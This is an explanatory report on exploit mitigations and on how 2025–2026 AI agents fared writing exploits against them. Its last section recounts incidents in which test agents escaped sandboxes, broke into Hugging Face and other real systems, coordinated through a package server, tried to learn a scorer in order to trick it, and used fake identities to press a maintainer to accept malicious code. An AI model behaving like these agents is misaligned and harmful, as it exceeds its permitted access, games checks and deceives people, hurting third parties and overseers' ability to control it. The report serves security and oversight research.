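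Even so, no vendor had adopted write integrity testing. The method has to analyse a whole program at once, but programs share libraries that other people compile separately. If a library lacks the protection, a harmless write to one of its objects can trigger a false alarm and stop the program. Szekeres and colleagues blame such problems for keeping both write integrity testing and CFI out of use.

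Strong defences spread later, when somebody reduced the overhead or work they required. Intel put shadow stacks into hardware, Apple tagged mainly small objects, and Google used Rust mostly for new Android code.

Vendors chose the oldest mitigations in the table of dates for their low overhead and compatibility, which favoured defences that block a single step of an exploit. These mitigations are therefore not a fair sample of what defenders could build. Their early failures are evidence about low-overhead defences, but much weaker evidence about the high-overhead ones that stayed in research papers.

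### Does a bypass mean failure?

Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* states that both mitigations are meant to make exploits more expensive to develop and less profitable. Microsoft did not expect them to stop every exploit, and at the time it knew of exploits that bypassed both in browsers and other applications, but of no remote exploit that did so in the services built into Windows. iTnews' *Security bleak for ageing Windows, IE* reports the economic argument behind this approach, which is that attackers will not develop an exploit that costs more than they expect to gain, and that a mitigation that breaks a common technique raises the cost of every exploit that relied on it. If so, the date of the first public bypass is a poor measure of whether a mitigation failed.

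Microsoft's counts in *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* give this argument some support. They cover remote code execution flaws in its products that attackers are known to have exploited. The 2010 figure for flaws exploited before a patch is the total minus the other two figures.

| When attackers first exploited the flaw | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a patch | 17 | 13 |
| Within 30 days after the patch | 42 | 6 |
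| Later | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 20 |

The number of Microsoft flaws that attackers exploited fell by 71 per cent in three years, during which bypasses of DEP and ASLR became routine. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws each year, while the number exploited kept falling from its 2010 peak.

But flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch came out accounted for 46 of the drop of 50. Quicker patching could explain much of that, and Microsoft lists it as a cause alongside mitigations. Mitigations could also produce this pattern if the extra work deterred attackers who relied on known flaws but not well-funded groups with access to unknown ones. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the counts.

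Later figures from Microsoft support this. TechRadar's *Zero day defenses are a good reason why you need the latest* reports that only 38 per cent of the zero-day exploits against Windows from 2015 to 2019 worked on the newest version. Matt Miller of Microsoft credited this largely to the mitigations in each release, according to Petri's *Research Shows Zero-Days Much Less Likely to Compromise Latest Windows OS Version*. But some exploits may have failed because attackers wrote them for the older versions their victims used.

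Mitigations can also make a type of bug unattractive to attackers. A news report on Vulners, a vulnerability database, quotes Microsoft as saying that attackers had in practice stopped going after stack corruption and moved to use-after-free bugs and return-oriented programming. But Ben Hawkes, who led Google's Project Zero, said in 2019 that progress in browser mitigations had stalled and that exploit developers were ahead for the time being, PortSwigger reports. He thought stronger sandboxes and site isolation were the best investments against attacks on data.

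### Counting zero-days

Yearly counts of zero-days do not show a decline. Stone (2020), of Project Zero, gives 28 for 2015, 25 for 2016, 22 for 2017 and 20 for 2019, with an unusually low number in 2018. Charrier and colleagues give 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The two series are not directly comparable because Project Zero counted only the kinds of product it researches. Both include only detected attacks, so the counts rise when detection improves and fall when attackers are more careful.

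A successful mitigation can even raise the number of zero-days counted. Charrier and colleagues found several attacks in 2025 that combined three or more flaws to reach one goal. If attackers once needed one flaw and now need three, ten attacks add 30 zero-days to the total instead of ten.

Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Memory errors made up roughly 35 per cent of all the zero-days. A record 48 per cent were in enterprise products, and about half of those were in security and networking products, where attackers could often get in by inserting commands into input or skipping a login check. The mitigations in the table do little against such flaws. Attackers may have moved from well-defended software to easier targets, though the Google team thinks they have also become better at hiding attacks on browsers.

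### What exploits cost

Prices should reflect the extra work more directly. *Jailbreaks wanted* (Hackett, 2015) reported an offer of $1 million for iPhone exploits. ForkLog reports that the broker Crowdfense has since offered up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit that needs no action from the phone's owner, and up to $5 million for Android. A sevenfold rise over about a decade is roughly 20 per cent a year, well above inflation.

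Public offers are a rough guide to what buyers pay. The two iPhone offers may not cover the same kind of exploit, and governments may want phone exploits more than they did in 2015. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero offered $20 million while two competitors advertised no more than $2.5 million and $3 million. Operation Zero's chief executive said the others were probably paying more than they advertised.

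Comparing products within one market removes some of this uncertainty. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* looked at brokers' price lists in early 2026 and found that exploits for edge devices, such as the firewalls and routers between a company's network and the internet, sold for much less than others. Demand for these exploits is strong, since state-backed spies used zero-days in edge and security devices more than in any other kind of product in 2025. The low price suggests that they are easier to find or build than exploits for phones.

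## 2025 and 2026: AI systems tested against standing mitigations

The dates and prices in the previous section mostly reflect what skilled people could do with weeks or months of work. Researchers can now give an AI agent a flawed program, leave the mitigations on, and record how far the agent gets and how much the attempt costs.

In 2025 agents were better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Bajaj and colleagues report that the AI systems in the final of a US defence research contest that August found 18 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Patch-to-PoC* that only one team had solved a Linux kernel task in the semi-final, and that the organisers left the kernel out of the final. Their own agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, received the patches for 100 kernel flaws and triggered 56 of them, at an average cost of about $4 per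 flaw. Triggering a flaw only crashes the kernel, and most mitigations act on the next stage, when the attacker tries to turn the crash into control of the kernel.

### The same flaws with mitigations off and on

ExploitGym, the set of 898 real flaws described in the first section, tests that stage. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to work. To succeed, it must read a secret that only code with unauthorised privileges can reach. An AI judge then checks that the agent used its assigned flaw.

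Wang and colleagues first ran every task with several mitigations off. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and its predecessor GPT-5.4 solved 54. Four other models each solved between 4 and 15.

The team then turned the mitigations on and reran only the tasks each model had solved. Ordinary programs had ASLR and stack canaries, and V8 had ASLR and its heap sandbox. The kernel had KASLR, and the agent could no longer use user namespaces to reach extra kernel code.

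| Model and target | Solved with mitigations off | Still solved with them on | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 23% |
| Mythos Preview, V8 | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Mythos Preview, Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary programs | 71 | 10 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, V8 | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5, Linux kernel | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, all targets | 54 | 3 | 6% |
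| Four other models, all targets | 38 | 0 | 0% |

The mitigations stopped most exploits but worked less well against stronger models, stopping 94 per cent of GPT-5.4's exploits, 83 per cent of GPT-5.5's and 71 per cent of Mythos Preview's. The kernel results cover too few tasks to rank the two best models. With 3 successes out of 12, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 57 per cent.

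The survival rates probably make the mitigations look more effective than they were. Each agent had one attempt per task, and exploitation depends partly on luck, so some tasks would have failed on a second attempt even with the mitigations off. The survival rates count those failures as the effect of the mitigations. The re-run also left out every task that a model had failed the first time, so Mythos Preview's 45 remaining successes, 5 per cent of the benchmark, are a lower bound on the number of tasks it could solve with the mitigations on.

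On the other hand, the agents could attack a target repeatedly and reset it after a crash, with nobody watching. ASLR and canaries depend partly on a defender noticing failed guesses, as the 2004 attack on Apache showed, so these mitigations might work better on a monitored server.

The agents mostly used known methods. They bypassed ASLR without learning a whole address, by overwriting part of it or guessing a few of its bits. They escaped the V8 sandbox through weak points that researchers had already described, and some got past KASLR with information leaked through side channels.

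An operator trying to confine an agent may care more about how often it obtained the secret through any flaw, not just the assigned one. Mythos Preview did so in 226 tasks, 69 more than its official score, and GPT-5.5 did so in 210, 90 more than its score. In the extra tasks, the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for a new one. The benchmark excludes these successes, even though the agent still ran code where it should not have been able to.

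The two-hour limit also held back the strongest model. Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks throughout a six-hour test, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first half hour. Both companies had turned off their safety filters for the main tests. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit.

### Every mitigation on in V8

Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in the same month. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, which runs with every mitigation on, as it does in released software. The agent receives the patch for each flaw and has 300 rounds of reasoning and action. ExploitBench records which of 16 capabilities the agent demonstrates, from running the faulty code to arbitrary code execution. A program checks each one, so the test needs no AI judge.

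Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that all the models they tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only the more recent ones could then control memory inside the V8 sandbox. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox, which it did for more than half of the flaws.

Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws in the standard test. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, count 21 because they include runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or to finish. In Lee and Brumley's results, GPT-5.5 was the only publicly available model to achieve code execution, and it did so on one flaw, using OpenAI's own agent software.

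Eighteen of 41 is 44 per cent, far above the 9 per cent of V8 tasks that Mythos Preview solved in ExploitGym with mitigations on. Much of that gap probably comes from which flaws were chosen and how much help the AI systems received. ExploitGym does not provide the patch, and it includes many flaws found by automated testing, some of which may be impossible to exploit. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which flaws a benchmark contains. Survival rates avoid part of this problem because they compare the same flaws with and without mitigations.

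For one flaw from 2023, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the known exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with someone who had written a known exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

Code execution in ExploitBench means control of the V8 process, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over one browser tab. The attacker is still inside Chrome's process sandbox.

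### Newer models

By September, ExploitBench could no longer measure the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score. The model might have seen published exploits for the flaws used in ExploitBench during training, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026.

GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. This must be an average over repeated attempts, since 39 per cent of 20 is not a whole number. The score may have fallen from 100 per cent because the model remembered some of the older exploits, or because the newer flaws are harder. During the test, the model also found two unknown V8 flaws and used them in an exploit, so it was not only repeating what it had read.

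noze gives GPT-6 Astra's ExploitGym score as 42.4 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for Mythos Preview in May. The two scores are comparable only if OpenAI used the same time limit and the same mitigation settings. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on one set of 226 challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

OpenAI also had experts assess GPT-6 Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, neither of which it named. The model found previously unknown flaws in both. When the browser opened a file the model had prepared, the model's exploit escaped the browser's process sandbox and ran commands on the computer. ExploitBench does not test for this kind of escape, because it ends inside the V8 process. In the operating system, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to root.

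### Exploits from recent patches

A patch shows attackers where a flaw is, and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who has not installed the patch. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. The models had no internet access.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
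|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Full exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Full exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

The Windows test is more informative about mitigations than the Firefox test, which used the JavaScript engine alone, so the models did not have to deal with the rest of the browser's defences. In the Windows test, the models attacked a running copy of Windows Server 2025 from an account with few rights, and an exploit counted only if it gained full control of the system. Claude Opus 4.8 read and wrote kernel memory and found the kernel's location, but could not combine these into a working exploit.

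Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. The model finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for at least one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category.

The team used past attacks as a human baseline. In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in 2023 a public exploit for the "Citrix Bleed" flaw took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

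These delays make a poor baseline because they include time when nobody was working on an exploit. A better test would give human experts the same 39 patches and time them. Still, a first exploit within an hour leaves defenders much less time than any of these past cases did. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of the devices in an organisation.

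### Android with its production defences

*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tested a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under conditions close to those on a real phone. Android phones run a version of the Linux kernel and receive fixes long after Linux developers publish them. The agent started from a published fix and had to write an ordinary Android app that took over the phone. KASLR, CFI and Android's limits on apps were all on.

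| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Published Linux kernel flaws, January 2024 to September 2026 | 10,301 |
| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Likely to corrupt or reveal memory | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a suitable Android kernel | 152 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Turned into a verified exploit | 17 |

The 17 exploits each took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost a median of $321. Including failed attempts and the initial screening, the cost was $1,692 per exploit. When the team ran each exploit ten times on a freshly started virtual phone, the median success rate was 90 per cent. The agent also adapted nine of the exploits to Google Pixel phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

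Once the agent could trigger a flaw, the mitigations did not often stop it. It exploited 17 of 38 such flaws (45 per cent). In 16 of the 21 failures it reached the team's $1,250 spending limit, and in the other five it concluded that no exploit was possible. A larger budget would probably have produced more exploits.

Android's limits on what an app can reach stopped many more flaws. The agent failed to trigger 114 of the 152 candidates, usually giving up after spending only a few dollars. In more than 60 per cent of those cases the app lacked a permission it needed, and in about 20 per cent Android had left out the relevant kernel feature. These results agree with the kernelCTF evidence that removing access to kernel features prevents attacks, and here the researchers could record the reason for each failure.

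### Where human experts were still needed

Bajaj and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion from the Linux kernel flaw that won them $10,000. Their agent worked out the flaw's cause in several hours without help. To exploit the flaw, it had to free the same memory twice, but a kernel check detected this and stopped the program. The agent spent two days trying to bypass the check.

A human expert then found a way to delay the second free using an unrelated part of the kernel. The check had not allowed for that delay. After more advice about how the kernel was managing memory, the agent completed the exploit. The team observed that the agent tried known techniques until one failed, whereas an expert could rule out unsuitable ones in advance. They concluded that people were still needed at critical steps in complex attacks on a hardened Linux kernel.

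They had used Claude Opus 4.6, which solved only one kernel task in ExploitGym, even with the mitigations off. Stronger models have since written kernel exploits without such help, including all 17 in the Android study. Ten of the 38 flaws in that study already had public exploits. The agent could not look these up, but it succeeded on seven of the ten. For Bad Epoll, a flaw from Google's kernelCTF programme, it gained full control of a test phone but damaged the kernel so badly that it could not finish the task.

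Human experts therefore still have an advantage on some hard flaws, particularly those that depend on precise timing. Calif's attack on Apple's memory tagging in May also relied on experts for the hardest part. But the advantage has shrunk quickly, and Bajaj and colleagues' conclusion probably applies more to models of early 2026 than to current ones.

### FreeBSD and Linux

In Anthropic's April assessment, Mythos Preview had very different results on two server operating systems. Carlini and colleagues report that, with no human help after the initial request, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of the server.

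The flaw was an ordinary stack overflow, but two standard defences were missing. FreeBSD's developers had compiled the kernel with the basic canary option instead of the strong one. The basic option protects character buffers, and this buffer held integers, so the compiler added no canary. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at a fixed address, so the model knew where to find code to reuse. The exploit is evidence that the model can find and exploit a flaw where these defences are missing, but not that it can defeat a canary or kernel address randomisation (KASLR).

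The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network. Anthropic scanned the kernel several thousand times, but the model could not exploit any of these flaws remotely. Anthropic attributes this to the kernel's layers of defences.

Mythos Preview did much better when it started with an ordinary account on the Linux machine. It wrote nearly a dozen exploits that combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control. In a separate test, it chose 40 known Linux flaws from a list of 100 and built working exploits for more than half. These results fit Cook's point that KASLR gives less protection against programs already running on the machine.

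### Friction and hard barriers

From these results, Carlini and colleagues argue that defences that work by making an attack tedious may become much weaker against attackers who use AI, because a language model can get through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers, such as KASLR and non-executable memory, to remain important.

In 1997, Solar Designer counted on differences between software versions as an obstacle to attackers. Shehada and Qian tested that obstacle by asking their agent to adapt each of its 17 exploits to two other kernels, a newer one in the same series and one from a neighbouring series. All 34 adaptations worked, at a median cost of about $12 within a series and $33 across series. Adapting an exploit to another version still takes some work, but at that price the work will hardly deter anyone.

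Missing source code is another kind of friction, but it did not prevent Mythos Preview from exploiting Windows flaws. The model had only compiled programs and automatic reconstructions of their code, and it exploited 38 per cent of the flaws. For Firefox, where it had the source of each change, it exploited 44 per cent. The two targets differ in too many ways for a precise comparison.

KASLR is harder to classify. It can count as a hard barrier because an attacker usually needs another flaw to get past it, but Mythos Preview repeatedly found one in Anthropic's own local tests. In one exploit it used a memory error to learn the kernel's location, and in another case it found that the kernel disclosed an address to ordinary programs by design. KASLR was also enabled for the Windows and Android exploits.

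KASLR adds work for a strong model that can already run code on a machine, but it rarely blocks the attack. It may still block remote attackers. The assessment does not separate KASLR's effect from that of Linux's other defences, so we don't know how much it contributed to the failure of the remote attacks.

Non-executable memory fits the description better because an information leak does not defeat it. However, Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit bypassed it with the usual technique of reusing code already in the kernel.

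A barrier that requires an attacker to find another flaw helps less when that flaw is easier to find. Suppose an exploit needs two flaws, and an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each. The attacker finds both 1 per cent of the time. If a better model raises each chance to 50 per cent, the attacker finds both 25 per cent of the time. Requiring a second flaw still helps, but a fivefold improvement in finding each flaw makes the complete attack 25 times more likely.

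Android's permission checks are a better example of a barrier that held. They do not rely on a secret, and they often kept the app from reaching the faulty code. An attacker would need a flaw in the checks, or a different kernel flaw in code that apps can reach.

### A hardened network

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whole networks as well as individual programs. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security controls. Unlike most earlier tests of this kind, it had no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose security design had been reviewed.

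OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its last run stopped by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

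A setup error made the network less secure than its designers intended, which gave the models a head start. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching. On a real network, defenders might have noticed the intruder during those five hours and cut off its access.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 70 per cent. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because they all used the same network with the same error. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in the same test is more informative, because it shows that the head start alone was not enough to get in.

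### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

Outside the tests, people and AI systems are finding flaws faster than vendors deliver fixes. Shehada and Qian counted 2,439 published Linux kernel flaws from 2025 and 5,031 from the first nine months of 2026, a monthly rate nearly three times as high. The count also depends on how readily kernel developers assign official numbers to bugs, so it does not show how many of the extra flaws are dangerous.

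Checking and fixing flaws still takes people's time. When Anthropic published its assessment in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. Carlini and colleagues explain that human reviewers check the most serious reports before passing them on, to avoid overwhelming the software's maintainers. Contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity estimate in 89 per cent of cases, so most of the unpatched reports are probably not false alarms.

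A published fix can also take months to reach users. For the flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited on Android, fixes reached Pixel phones a median of 181 days after Linux developers published them, although this median covers only eight combinations of flaw and phone. Only 3 of the 17 flaws appeared in Google's Android security bulletins, so most phone makers and users had little warning that the others mattered.

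How often attackers use AI to write such exploits is much less clear. Bajaj and colleagues cite an estimate that about 31 per cent of security breaches in 2026 began with a software flaw, but the estimate does not separate exploits written by AI from those written by people. The tests measure what a model can do with a known target, enough time and no one trying to stop it. A real attacker also has to choose victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues tested none of these steps.

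## July to December 2026: AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, on some of its newest models. Several agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other organisations then searched their records. By October Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had also disclosed that agents in their tests had acted against outside people or systems without permission.

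### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in. The agents had been assigned flaws to exploit, with OpenAI's safety filters off. They had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package server. On 8 July they began using a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

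Two days later an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset. Agents used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of the company's production workers, gain administrator-level access to a group of its machines and download four private code repositories. They got from a single worker to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led to an investigation that found the connection, which OpenAI made public on 21 July.

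OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 26 May agents reached the internet through a different flaw in Artifactory, and a team at the company noticed forbidden internet use at about that time. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. Artifactory crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI found that agents had taken it over. The company rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again within about a day.

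Other barriers failed too. On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked its direct attempt to reach the internet, so it went through Artifactory instead. On 19 July agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape a container on OpenAI's own systems. But most of the flaws in OpenAI's account were logic errors in how software handled credentials or input, not memory errors.

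Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

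Many of these agents were working on tasks that no model has ever solved. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym has 198 such tasks out of 898, and they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The two reports differ on what the agents were seeking from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so only OpenAI gives an account of the earlier warnings.

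OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment, required virtual machines for high-risk code and restricted internet access. It has also extended a monitor that reads models' reasoning and actions and can page staff at any hour. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alarm might not have been enough, because staff responded to an alarm in June but let the test continue.

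The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face case, OpenAI described another in which a model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI paused the unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Tests left open to the internet

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in six of those runs. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had left the connection open.

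| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and then a security company's database | Continued, while describing the internet as simulated |
| An internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

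The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident from January, which it had found in August. The first review had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

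Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and added stronger hints that the internet was real. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued when the researchers reran it. The open connection let the models reach real companies, but it does not explain why they continued after signs that the companies were real.

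Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now has a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape that environment before they run. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and give the model explicit limits. A prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of saying it has no access.

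Three more companies disclosed incidents in tests run by Irregular. Willison quotes an early August statement from OpenAI about a model that attacked a real website because the fictional target's name matched the site's address. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, and Google said it ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google knew about the intrusions by July but disclosed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. It said they had caused no harm and did not warrant disclosure.

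The same contractor, Irregular, ran all these tests, so the cases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google should not count as four independent failures. They may reflect one mistake in Irregular's set-up that affected several customers.

An outside tester, the American company Frontier Security, reported on 6 August that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had left a sandbox developed by AISI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* adds that the test concerned defensive skills and that the model did not hack anyone else. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the escape to a configuration flaw that the model exploited.

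### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks, one of them new. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately gave them access to the open internet so they could download tools, and it turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking.

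AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. The figures below are calculated from AISI's totals for each model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier agents. The difference between the models may therefore be less certain than it appears in the table.

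In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The model also sent messages and files to real people. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful.

This activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, since nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

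AISI had misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly concluded that no permitted solution existed. This may have encouraged the unauthorised actions, but some agents behaved the same way when the prompt was correct. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It is now limiting internet access on its simulated networks, adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checking that each task can be solved as intended.

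The AISI sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. The sandbox worked as designed, but it was not designed to protect people on the internet.

### Agents doing other work

Some later cases did not come from hacking tests. In June, an OpenAI agent on a health research task got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The Australian public learned of this only in September, and the prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI has since added monitoring so that staff can stop training at once if a model misuses the internet.

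Also in September, four outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents doing web research had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Willison notes that test edits to one of these sites began on 11 May, about four months before the report. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records and found edits, heavy traffic and unsuccessful attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

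In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had used live government websites. They submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). They also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents used the real visa site after practice environments failed to load. They submitted most of the applications after Anthropic had disclosed its first incidents.

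The White House responded by requiring AI companies to immediately disclose unauthorised agent behaviour (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). In Australia, a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What failed in each case

| Case | What the agents were doing | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Exploiting assigned flaws | Agents defeated a technical barrier |
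| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in tests by Irregular | Hacking exercises | A boundary set up wrongly |
| Kimi K3 | A defensive security test | A boundary set up wrongly, which the model then exploited |
| AISI | A hacking challenge | Agents misused access they had been granted |
| OpenAI and public wikis | Web research | Agents misused access they had been granted |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Health research | Apparently the same, plus a weakness in the portal |
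| Anthropic and government websites | Tests with practice environments | Real sites were reachable when practice ones failed |

In August CNN reported that Meta's breach resulted from an inadvertent error, "similar to previously disclosed incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic". The comparison fits the Anthropic incidents and OpenAI's case at Irregular, but not the AISI test, where internet access was deliberate.

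In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got past a working restriction by finding previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which OpenAI had deliberately let them use. Poor configuration made this easier, because many agents shared the same Artifactory login and at least one machine ran a Linux kernel with a published flaw. But fixing both problems would not have removed the flaws in Artifactory.

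### How much the cases can tell

The Hugging Face case shows that agents can defeat a technical barrier without a human attacker directing them, but it does not show how often this happens. Anthropic's first review found incidents in about 1 in 23,500 runs, while AISI found them in about 1 in 12. The rates differ mainly because every AISI agent had open internet access and most of the agents in Anthropic's review probably did not.

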